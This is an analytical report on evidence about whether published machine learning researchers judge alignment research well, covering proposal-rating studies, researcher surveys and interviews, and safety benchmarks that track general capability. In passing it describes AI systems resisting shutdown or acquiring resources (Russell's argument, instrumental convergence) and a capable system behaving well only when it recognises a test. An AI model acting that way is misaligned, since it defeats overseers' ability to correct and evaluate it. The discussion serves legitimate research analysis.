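Using more experts would help if their errors were independent. If 25 people were each right 62 percent of the time, their majority view would then be right about 89 percent of the time. No employer will ask 25 researchers about every applicant's proposal, but a funder could do it once to build a good test.

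TASTE may understate how well experts agree about real proposals. A single AI system wrote all the proposals, and the team's procedure cut 80 drafts per question to three and polished them into the same short format. The final proposals were rather alike, and 72 percent of all scores were 2s or 3s. Proposals from real applicants vary more. Some misunderstand the problem or repeat published work, and experts would presumably agree about those.

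This objection is plausible, and the higher agreement on pairs with large score gaps supports it. But Baig and colleagues also asked researchers to compare AI-written proposals with rephrased human ones, and agreement was again around 50 percent. That exercise had no discussion stage or confidence ratings, and the team had forced both kinds of proposal into a similar style, so it isn't a fair test of real proposals either. An evaluator who reads an applicant's own proposal can more reliably rule out bad ideas than rank good ones.

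### Forecasting which idea will work

Experiments can supply a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. One pair might be two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training. The team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, including alignment. These researchers averaged 18.6 papers each, ranging from 2 to 90, and 68 percent had published on the topic they judged.

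The majority view of the five experts, who had nearly 19 papers each, was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 percent), no better than chance. With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34 to 64 percent, and the pairs came from a subset that Wen and colleagues call challenging.

Wen and colleagues also give a higher figure of 60 percent, counting only the most accurate expert on each topic. They picked those experts using the same pairs they scored them on, so luck inflates the result. If five people flipped coins for nine pairs, the luckiest would get about 69 percent right on average. The 60 percent is therefore not evidence that any of the experts could forecast.

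The experts did agree with each other more than chance would predict, though. Each agreed with their group's majority 75 percent of the time, while coin-flippers in groups of five would do so 69 percent of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Across 45 pairs, that difference is too large to be luck. Yet the experts were no more accurate for agreeing, and the agreement formula can't detect when this happens.

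The outcomes were partly predictable. An AI model that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs, and on 64 percent of the 45 that the experts judged. People might learn to predict outcomes this well with enough practice, but ordinary research careers give them few chances to make a forecast and see it checked. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and a researcher choosing a six-month project would presumably think for longer.

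### Ratings before and after the work

Forecasting which of two methods scores higher is a narrow skill. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested something closer to what a funder does. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by people and 24 by an AI model. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other researchers had rated the ideas before the experiments, and a new group of 58 rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

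The early ratings barely predicted the later ones. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ones. Pooling the two gives about 0.02, with a 95 percent range from roughly −0.3 to 0.33. That range rules out a strong observed correlation, but noisy ratings could still be hiding a real relationship. For example, if the early scores had a reliability of 0.3 and the later ones 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.23.

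The other main result is that scores fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. Before the work, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The difference after the work could be chance when each idea counts once, but the larger fall for the AI ideas is clear. Noise can't explain it, because random errors would mostly cancel out in averages like these, so the reviewers must have shared a tendency to overrate the AI ideas.

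The written reviews suggest this happened because people judging an idea on paper often assumed that the method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. Once they had results, they noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high running costs. The early ratings come from the same group's previous study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). In that study, an idea's overall score correlated at 0.85 with its excitement rating and at only 0.10 with its feasibility rating.

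All 79 reviewers in that earlier study had at least two papers, with an average of 15, and 72 had reviewed for major conferences or journals. The team split each idea's reviewers into two halves, which agreed 56 percent of the time on which ideas were in the top or bottom quarter. By the same measure, agreement was 66 percent for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 72 percent for papers about language models at ICLR 2024. Published researchers evidently judge finished papers more consistently than ideas, and they get much more practice with papers, by writing and reviewing them.

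All 43 of these ideas were about prompting, and only six concerned safety. Prompting methods are quick to test, but their results are hard to predict because small changes in wording can matter. Researchers might find it easier to judge in advance a proposal to check whether a safety test measures what it is supposed to, since the proposal's value depends less on a new method working.

### Experimental judgement and seniority

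*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated experiment design from coding. Each of 24 experts received a fixed problem, such as defending a model against adversarial prompts. The expert described experiments in words, an AI agent ran them, and the expert decided what to try next, with up to 40 hours of computing time. The final score depended only on how well the resulting system performed on data the expert had not seen.

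This is a good way to test an applicant's experimental judgement, because neither coding speed nor judges' opinions affect the result. It doesn't test how well applicants choose problems, though. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, which many alignment questions lack. The best AI model matched the top experts' results with less than half the computing time, so employers may soon need this skill less in people. The experts had worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but there were too few on each task to tell whether a stronger publication record went with better experiments.

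Better evidence on seniority comes from outside machine learning. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals to read short research pitches and guess which of four tiers of journal had published each one. Their majority vote was right 41.6 percent of the time, excluding ties, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Individual raters, including a second panel of 174 junior researchers, agreed with one another barely more than expected by chance. Gong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which neither career stage nor editorial experience made reviewers more consistent.

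The editors had some knowledge of what journals in their own field accept. An experienced machine learning researcher probably has similar knowledge of what NeurIPS accepts. That would help them publish more papers, but it might not make them any better at choosing alignment problems.

### Which directions researchers favour

Alignment researchers agree more about broad directions than about individual proposals. In early 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 of them, recruited mainly through online forums. The respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and about interpretability. They were less keen on getting AI systems to solve alignment, and least keen on theoretical work. They also predicted one another's preferences accurately. An applicant who proposes work in a popular direction may therefore have good judgement, or may just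 know what the field likes.

The same respondents generally thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed in time and that current work did not cover the range of plausible approaches well. If they were right, an unusual proposal could be worth more than a popular one.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked about much narrower topics in a newer survey, *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security, and 53 did so. Respondents rated each area's importance and judged whether $10 million over two years would produce clear progress. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities took six of the top ten places, and monitoring of AI agents also ranked highly. Respondents considered some work on understanding models' inner workings very important but not tractable on that budget.

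The ranking is weak evidence about any single area. The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about five per area, and the top-ranked area's perfect score for importance came from only three people. O'Brien and colleagues also told respondents to rate only areas they knew, and people tend to think well of the area they chose to work in. Because the survey recruited mainly people who had written key papers in each area, it can't show whether researchers without papers would have ranked the areas differently.

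### The study that would settle it

None of these studies compares people's judgement scores with their publication records. Several collected both kinds of data, but most had other aims. Benchmarks of research taste mainly test AI models, and they don't all measure the same thing. *IdeaTaste* (2026), for example, counts a choice as matching human taste if researchers later pursued it, and warns that this is not a measure of quality.

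The test of problem choice outlined earlier would provide the answer. Researchers with a strong, weak or no publication record would judge the same pairs of alignment proposals before other people carry them out. The people rating the results should not know who made which forecast.

The number of pairs each person judges matters as much as the number of people. Suppose researchers are right 60 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between researchers, and the true correlation between accuracy and publication record is 0.3. If each person judged nine pairs, as in Wen and colleagues' study, most of the differences in their scores would be due to luck, and the study would need about 1,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the relationship. With 100 pairs each, it would need about 170 people.

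Carrying out 200 proposals would be the main expense. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. At those rates, 100 hours of work on each proposal would cost about $520,000, excluding computing costs. Experienced alignment researchers would charge far more, although AI agents could now do much of the engineering. Each participant would spend 15 hours judging 100 pairs at nine minutes each.

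A funder could start with a cheaper test by asking applicants to forecast the results of projects it has already funded but that are not yet published. The results would arrive within months, and the test would cost almost nothing extra. However, someone has already judged these projects worth funding, so they vary less than proposals in general, and this restriction of range would make the forecasts look less useful than they are. The funder would also learn nothing about the proposals it turned down.

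## Surveys and interviews of published machine learning researchers

Asking published researchers what they know and think about alignment is far easier than testing how well they choose problems. Their answers can show whether people with strong publication records already understand the subject or want to work on it, but are much weaker evidence of how good those people would be at alignment research.

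Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 675 AI researchers which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and only 35 percent chose a slower one. Opinion has probably shifted, although the questions differ and the samples may too.

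AI Impacts has asked about alignment itself since 2016, so its surveys are more useful here. It ran another survey in 2024, but its methods *FAQ*, dated 31 October 2025, still listed the results as coming soon. The detailed figures below are from 2023.

### What conference authors think of the alignment problem

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts emailed everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at the AI conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Of these, 2,778 (15 percent) replied. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that the 58 percent of respondents with papers at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

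About half of the respondents read a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. He argues that the danger comes from a system's ability to make high-quality decisions, meaning decisions whose expected outcomes score well on the goal its designers gave it. That goal may not match human values, which are very hard to specify. He adds that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep running and to acquire resources, because both help it do its task.

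Russell adds that when a goal depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, so "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant, and its goal includes output and cost but not the temperature of the river that cools the plant. If making more of the product heats the river, the system will heat it as far as it can.

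AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the questions that followed and the answers.

| Question | Number who answered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" | 1,322 | Not a real problem 5%, not an important one 9%, moderately important 32%, very important 41%, among the most important in the field 13% |
| "How valuable is it to work on this problem today", compared with other problems in AI? | 1,321 | Much less 8%, less 22%, as valuable 39%, more 22%, much more 9% |
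| "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" | 1,274 | Much easier 3%, easier 10%, as hard 30%, harder 36%, much harder 21% |

More than half of the respondents called the problem at least very important, and more than half thought it harder than other problems. But similar shares thought working on it today was more valuable (31 percent) and less valuable (30 percent) than other AI research. These answers are compatible, since a researcher may think a problem is important and still doubt that anyone can make progress on it yet. An applicant's statement that alignment is important is therefore very weak evidence of what they would choose to work on.

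In 2016, AI Impacts found that about two thirds of researchers called the problem at least moderately important, and about a third considered it at least as valuable to work on as other problems. By 2023 those shares had risen to 86 and 70 percent. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Most of that rise came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, though only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that a 2019 follow-up used different wording for many of the questions, so there are no comparable figures between 2016 and 2022.

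The response rate was 15 percent, so worried people could be overrepresented. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. It also found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 percent, for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. Even if people who consider alignment very important had been twice as likely to reply as others, their true share would be 0.54 / (2 − 0.54), or about 37 percent.

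### Whether a stronger record goes with different views

AI Impacts also compared, by seniority, how likely respondents thought it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would turn out extremely badly for humanity. The term means AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Respondents | Share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
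| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| At least 5 years in their current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years | 48.0% |

Citations made little difference. The groups overlap, since someone with 10,000 citations also counts among those with at least 100, so the real differences between more-cited and less-cited people are somewhat larger than they look, but they show no consistent trend. Time in the field had a clearer effect, with newer researchers more worried. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a reanalysis of the 2022 wave, also found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more concerned about the risks and more sympathetic to alignment research. Some of its groups were small, and it presents the results only as a rough guide.

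Newcomers may see the problem more clearly, or they may simply have started their careers after AI systems became impressive. Neither survey shows which explanation is right. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were also only 69 percent as likely to take part in the 2023 survey as the average person contacted, so senior researchers are underrepresented.

A bigger limitation for judging publication records is that AI Impacts contacted only people who had recently published at a leading venue. Its survey can be used to compare people with long and short records, but not to compare published researchers with people who have no papers.

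### Interviews with 97 researchers

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, came closer to comparing people's records with their understanding of alignment. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, accepted or not, and the other five through recommendations. Most of the 97 were early in their careers. Thirty-eight were doctoral students, and the median h-index was 8.

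In early 2022, 76 percent of these researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Gates explained the problem and asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation. But 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. Counting only those who never called it invalid would reduce the 55 to at most 37.

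Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 (24 percent) were potentially interested. The share for the whole group is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or who thought very advanced AI would never arrive. If none of the others was interested, the share would be 13 percent. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Many of those who declined said they had other priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

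Gates and a colleague then compared the answers with each person's h-index, which was available for 87 of the 97. People who rejected the alignment argument, and a related argument that intelligent systems will have reasons to avoid being switched off, had a lower average h-index than people who accepted them. But people with a higher h-index were no more interested in working on alignment. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept the arguments (correlation 0.37 among 67 people, 95 percent range roughly 0.15 to 0.56).

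This seems to be the closest thing to a direct test of whether researchers with stronger publication records understand alignment better. It weakly suggests that they do, if accepting the arguments counts as understanding them, but there are several reasons not to rely on it.

One person can distort an average h-index. Without one extreme outlier, the mean was 14.5 and the highest value was 87. In a group of 40 people, one person with an h-index of 87 raises the average by nearly 2 points. Researchers in computer vision and language processing were more likely to reject the alignment argument, and those in reinforcement learning were more likely to accept it. Typical h-indices vary between fields, so part of the difference may come from what people work on. The university result is also hard to interpret, because a university's rank measures prestige at least as much as it measures a person's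 research.

In the analysis, one person did most of the sorting of remarks into categories such as "valid", and Gates did not systematically double-check it. The speakers' identities were not hidden during the sorting, so an ambiguous remark by a well-known researcher might have been read generously. Gates also compared dozens of pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons. The university correlation, with a p-value of about 0.0018, would remain significant after a standard correction for up to 27 comparisons but not for many more.

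Five to six months later, Gates asked 86 of the interviewees what had changed, and 82 replied. Just over half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. None of the people who did something new had said in the interview that they were interested in working on alignment. That could be chance, since if interest and action were unrelated, the probability that none of the 13 interested people did something new would be about 12 percent (0.85¹³). But the results provide no evidence that an employer can predict what someone will do by asking whether they are interested.

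### What researchers have heard of

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how well AI experts knew particular ideas in alignment and machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and estimates that about 10 percent replied. Of the 111 respondents, 66 percent were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

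One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal. The system described earlier that keeps people away from its off switch is an example, since it would do so whether its goal was to win at chess or to cure a disease.

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard the name: all respondents | Academics |
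|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 80% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 0% |
| Markov random fields (a way to map which variables depend on each other) | 41% | 44% |
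| Empirical risk minimisation (choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data) | 43% | 26% |

In Field's survey, 21 percent of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 16 percent knew a little about it, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract incorrectly describes the 21 percent as the share who had heard of it.

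The safety researchers knew some machine learning concepts less well than other respondents did, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. There were only about ten of them, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge, so this is weak evidence about safety researchers in general. It is consistent with the worry that people who come to alignment without a machine learning background may need to learn more of the technical material.

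Knowing a term is also a poor measure of understanding the idea behind it. Fifty-one percent of Field's respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI systems, but only 37 percent knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so some evidently accepted the idea without knowing what it was called. Similarly, a quarter of the academics knew at most the name of empirical risk minimisation, although many of them presumably use it whenever they train a model.

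People who knew AI safety terms were more worried about AI risk. Fifteen percent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI system, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was negatively correlated (−0.30) with agreement with the same statement. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research.

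The safety researchers account for some of that pattern, since they knew the terms and hardly any of them thought an off switch would be enough. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was two points higher than everyone else's on Field's scale from 0 to 4, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.15. Worried people may also seek out the literature. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages at random, two of which warned about AI, and found no statistically significant change in their views.

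### Unfamiliarity and poor judgement

These figures need not discourage anyone hiring published researchers, because unfamiliarity with alignment is mostly not a sign of poor judgement. Someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence can learn what it means in a few minutes and read the main arguments about it in a weekend, whereas a weekend of reading won't fix poor judgement.

About 57 of the 97 researchers Gates interviewed had never heard of AI alignment. After hearing the argument, 30 of them (53 percent) called it valid at some point, as did about 25 of the 40 (63 percent) who had heard of alignment before. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Most of the researchers who accepted the argument had therefore not heard of AI alignment before the interview.

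Whether someone accepts an argument is still a crude measure of judgement, and the reasons people gave for rejecting it reveal more. One common objection was that developers would test AI systems and catch any problems before release. A strong candidate might raise this objection but then notice that a capable system could behave well only when it recognises a test. Another objection was that perfect alignment isn't necessary, which is reasonable if the person can say how much misalignment would be tolerable and how to measure it. An interviewer learns more by following up on such answers than by recording whether the applicant agrees that alignment matters.

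Expressed attitudes can also depend heavily on wording. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked others the same question about every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ by 69 years. If a small change in wording can move experts' forecasts that far, an employer shouldn't read much into whether an applicant calls alignment "very" or "moderately" important.

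Many published researchers have also formed opinions about AI risk without studying it much. In a 2023 survey, 55 percent of the 671 people asked thought that other people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Only about a tenth of all respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The 55 percent may be right about the general public, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that someone with many papers and a confident opinion about AI risk has read much about it.

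All of this evidence is getting old. Gates's interviews took place before ChatGPT, and Field's paper dates from January 2025. Since then, safety papers have become more common at the main conferences, and warnings about losing control of AI have reached the general news. In September 2026, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control very soon. Far more than 41 percent of conference authors have probably heard of alignment by now.

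If more machine learning researchers have now heard of alignment, not having heard of it is stronger evidence that a researcher lacks curiosity. To use invented numbers, suppose that in 2022 half of the most curious researchers had never heard of alignment, along with 65 percent of the least curious. The least curious were then only 1.3 times as likely not to have heard of it. If the shares are now 5 and 20 percent, they are 4 times as likely. Having heard of alignment is now almost no evidence of curiosity, because nearly everyone has.

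A funder could distinguish unfamiliarity with alignment from poor judgement by paying people with and without machine learning papers to do the same week of alignment reading. Each person would then critique an alignment plan, and experienced researchers would grade the critiques without knowing who had published. With about 63 people in each group, the funder would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups' average grades.

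## What accepted papers treat as a good problem

Accepted papers show which problems researchers and their reviewers treated as worth solving, whereas surveys record what researchers say about alignment. A common worry is that the main conferences favour capabilities-style framing, in which the goal is to raise a measured score on a task. If they do, a long publication record could indicate habits poorly suited to alignment research.

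### One question, posed in two ways

To study whether a language model is honest, a researcher working in the capabilities style might choose TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. If the model answers 55 percent correctly, the researcher looks for a training method that raises this to 70 percent. The paper then has a baseline, a new method and a table showing that the new method scores higher.

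Another researcher might first ask how a model could score 70 percent without being honest. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) cites a distinction between truthful statements, which match the world, and honest ones, which match what the model believes. Suppose the original model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions but gives false answers to 5 of those, and gets the other 40 wrong. It scores 55 percent. The retrained model knows 90 answers, gives false answers to 20 of them, and scores 70 percent. The score has risen by 15 points, but the share of known answers that the model reports honestly has fallen from 92 to 78 percent. To discover this, the researcher needs a way to find out what the model believes, which is much harder than improving the score.

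Some safety scores are very easy to game. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks a model whether records of AI agents at work show unsafe behaviour. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that a program that always answers "unsafe" scores a higher F1 than five of the 21 models they tested, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's recall is 1 and its precision is 0.527, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69.

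Scores still provide quick feedback and let other people check a claim. Researchers can also combine them with a broader check of a model's behaviour, as Anthropic did in August 2026 when it had AI agents look for ways to reduce deception and other alignment failures. The agents tried to raise scores on safety benchmarks, and a separate audit then examined the resulting model's behaviour over longer conversations. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Capabilities-style framing becomes a problem when nobody checks behaviour beyond the benchmark.

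### What highly cited papers value

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every sentence that presented some property of research as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

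Performance appeared as a value in 96 percent of the papers, generalisation in 89 percent, building on past work in 88 percent, quantitative evidence in 85 percent, efficiency in 84 percent and novelty in 77 percent. Sixty-eight percent never mentioned a social need that the work might serve, and only 4 percent made a rigorous case connecting the work to one. Of the 100 papers, only one discussed possible negative effects, and one other mentioned them briefly.

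Annotators agreed only moderately about which values a paper contained. On the 40 percent of papers that two people annotated, agreement was 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the disagreement is very unlikely to change the finding that most papers, 98 of them, made no mention of harm.

The figure for performance is weaker evidence about alignment than it seems, because even a paper on detecting lies would count as valuing performance if it reported how many lies it caught. Almost every paper in the sample valued performance, so finding this in an applicant's papers tells us almost nothing about the applicant. The image-model applicant's four papers probably all report improved scores, but so would nearly anyone else's. A paper about how a popular method fails would be more informative because such papers are rarer.

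The lack of discussion of harm is more relevant, since alignment researchers have to ask how a successful method could go wrong. But half the sample dates from 2008 and 2009, when machine learning systems could do much less damage, and all of it predates ChatGPT, so the study now mainly shows what the field used to reward.

Its successor, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), covers far more papers in less depth. It uses word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 86 computer science venues between 2013 and 2022. Subfields of AI such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Computer architecture and operating systems stressed efficiency and performance, so an emphasis on performance isn't unique to machine learning. Mentions of seven of the ten values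 became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, perhaps only because authors learned to advertise their work better.

Birhane and colleagues tried automatic methods and found that they favour obvious values and miss subtler ones. Jiang and colleagues' word lists matched human annotations reasonably well, with F1 scores from 0.71 to 0.88, but abstracts have little room to discuss doubts about a method. Jiang and colleagues also warn against using their data to judge an individual researcher's work.

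### Whether safety scores measure safety

A paper about safety can still amount to capabilities work if the safety score it reports rises whenever models get better at everything. Ren and colleagues tested how often this happens. They gave 26 chat models twelve ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the scores on a common scale. They then computed a capability score for each model, using the weighted combination of tests that best separated the models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in test scores. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

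| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of models on long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

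For comparison, the ordinary tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. By that standard, the first four benchmarks in the table are capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined had high correlations. On sycophancy, by contrast, more capable models were worse at resisting the user's view.

The choice of formula can determine the result. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, one measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09, while one that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24, which is much worse, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across language models,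 Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5 percent between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1 percent between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone. An applicant who claims to have produced a better-calibrated model may therefore have produced only a more accurate one.

Twenty-six models is a small sample. If they were independent, the 81 percent for TruthfulQA would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 62 to 91 percent. Several came from the same developers, so the uncertainty is probably greater. Wang and colleagues' results show how misleading a small sample can be. Among their first nine models, the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on a standard knowledge test. Among 20 models, the correlation was 0.16.

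People also disagree about what a high correlation means. In the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by the team behind *Safetywashing*, one commenter pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so a benchmark that correlates with capability could still be measuring safety well. A team member agreed that the correlations depend on which models are tested and don't show causation. The summary also says that ideal training methods would make safety properties improve along with capability, which would produce the high correlations that *Safetywashing* treats as a warning.

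Safety training can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation for TruthfulQA was still 70 percent among base models, which have not had the additional training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a more general version of the dispute, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) counts it as good news that more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, but adds that the improvement isn't keeping up with the rising stakes. How good the news is depends on whether those measures distinguish alignment from capability. A low or negative correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon.

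The largest follow-up supports part of the original finding. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and kept 48 for the main analysis. Scores on benchmarks about ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability, positively or negatively, than with scores on other benchmarks with the same label. Benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so these benchmarks clearly measured something other than general ability.

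In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. They also found that benchmarks using a language model to grade free-form answers resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. Some weak correlations between bias tests may be legitimate, since "bias" covers many different things.

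When a paper's method raises a safety score, an evaluator should check whether it raised the score by more than a generally better model would have. If a method adds 5 points to a safety benchmark and the next version of the same model adds 8 without it, the authors may have worked on a problem that was going away anyway.

The conferences do publish this kind of criticism. NeurIPS accepted *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, in its 2024 datasets and benchmarks track. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of claims about what AI systems can do, uses that paper as a model and also describes a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from top conferences that recommended eight improvements to their design. The preprint abstract of *Safetywashing* begins with growing interest in AI safety, while the conference abstract begins with the observation that scores on popular machine learning benchmarks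 correlate with model size. The authors may have adapted their pitch for machine learning reviewers, or they may just have rewritten it between drafts.

### How many safety papers the conferences accept

A count published in July 2026 shows how quickly the subject has grown. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main conferences from 2019 onwards, and its figures for 2026 include ICLR and ICML but not NeurIPS.

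| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 so far | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into four classes: AI safety, meaning misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems; truthfulness, reliability and explaining models' decisions; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities, which covered everything else. The model then placed each safety paper in one of 17 subfields and rated how central safety was to it.

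The count comes with a caveat that the boundaries between classes are fuzzy, but errors are unlikely to explain the growth. Only 0.3 percent of papers in 2019 received the safety label, so the model can't have mislabelled more than 0.3 percent of ordinary papers as safety papers that year. The same error rate would account for fewer than 40 of the 999 papers labelled safety in 2026. The rate may have risen, since more authors now mention safety in passing to explain why their work matters, but it would have to be many times higher to explain the growth.

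Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training has 457, adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) has 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) has 286. Together these four subfields make up 73 percent of the safety papers. Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception, and 27 are about the theory of agents. Control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, has 9. Research that builds misaligned models to study them has 5.

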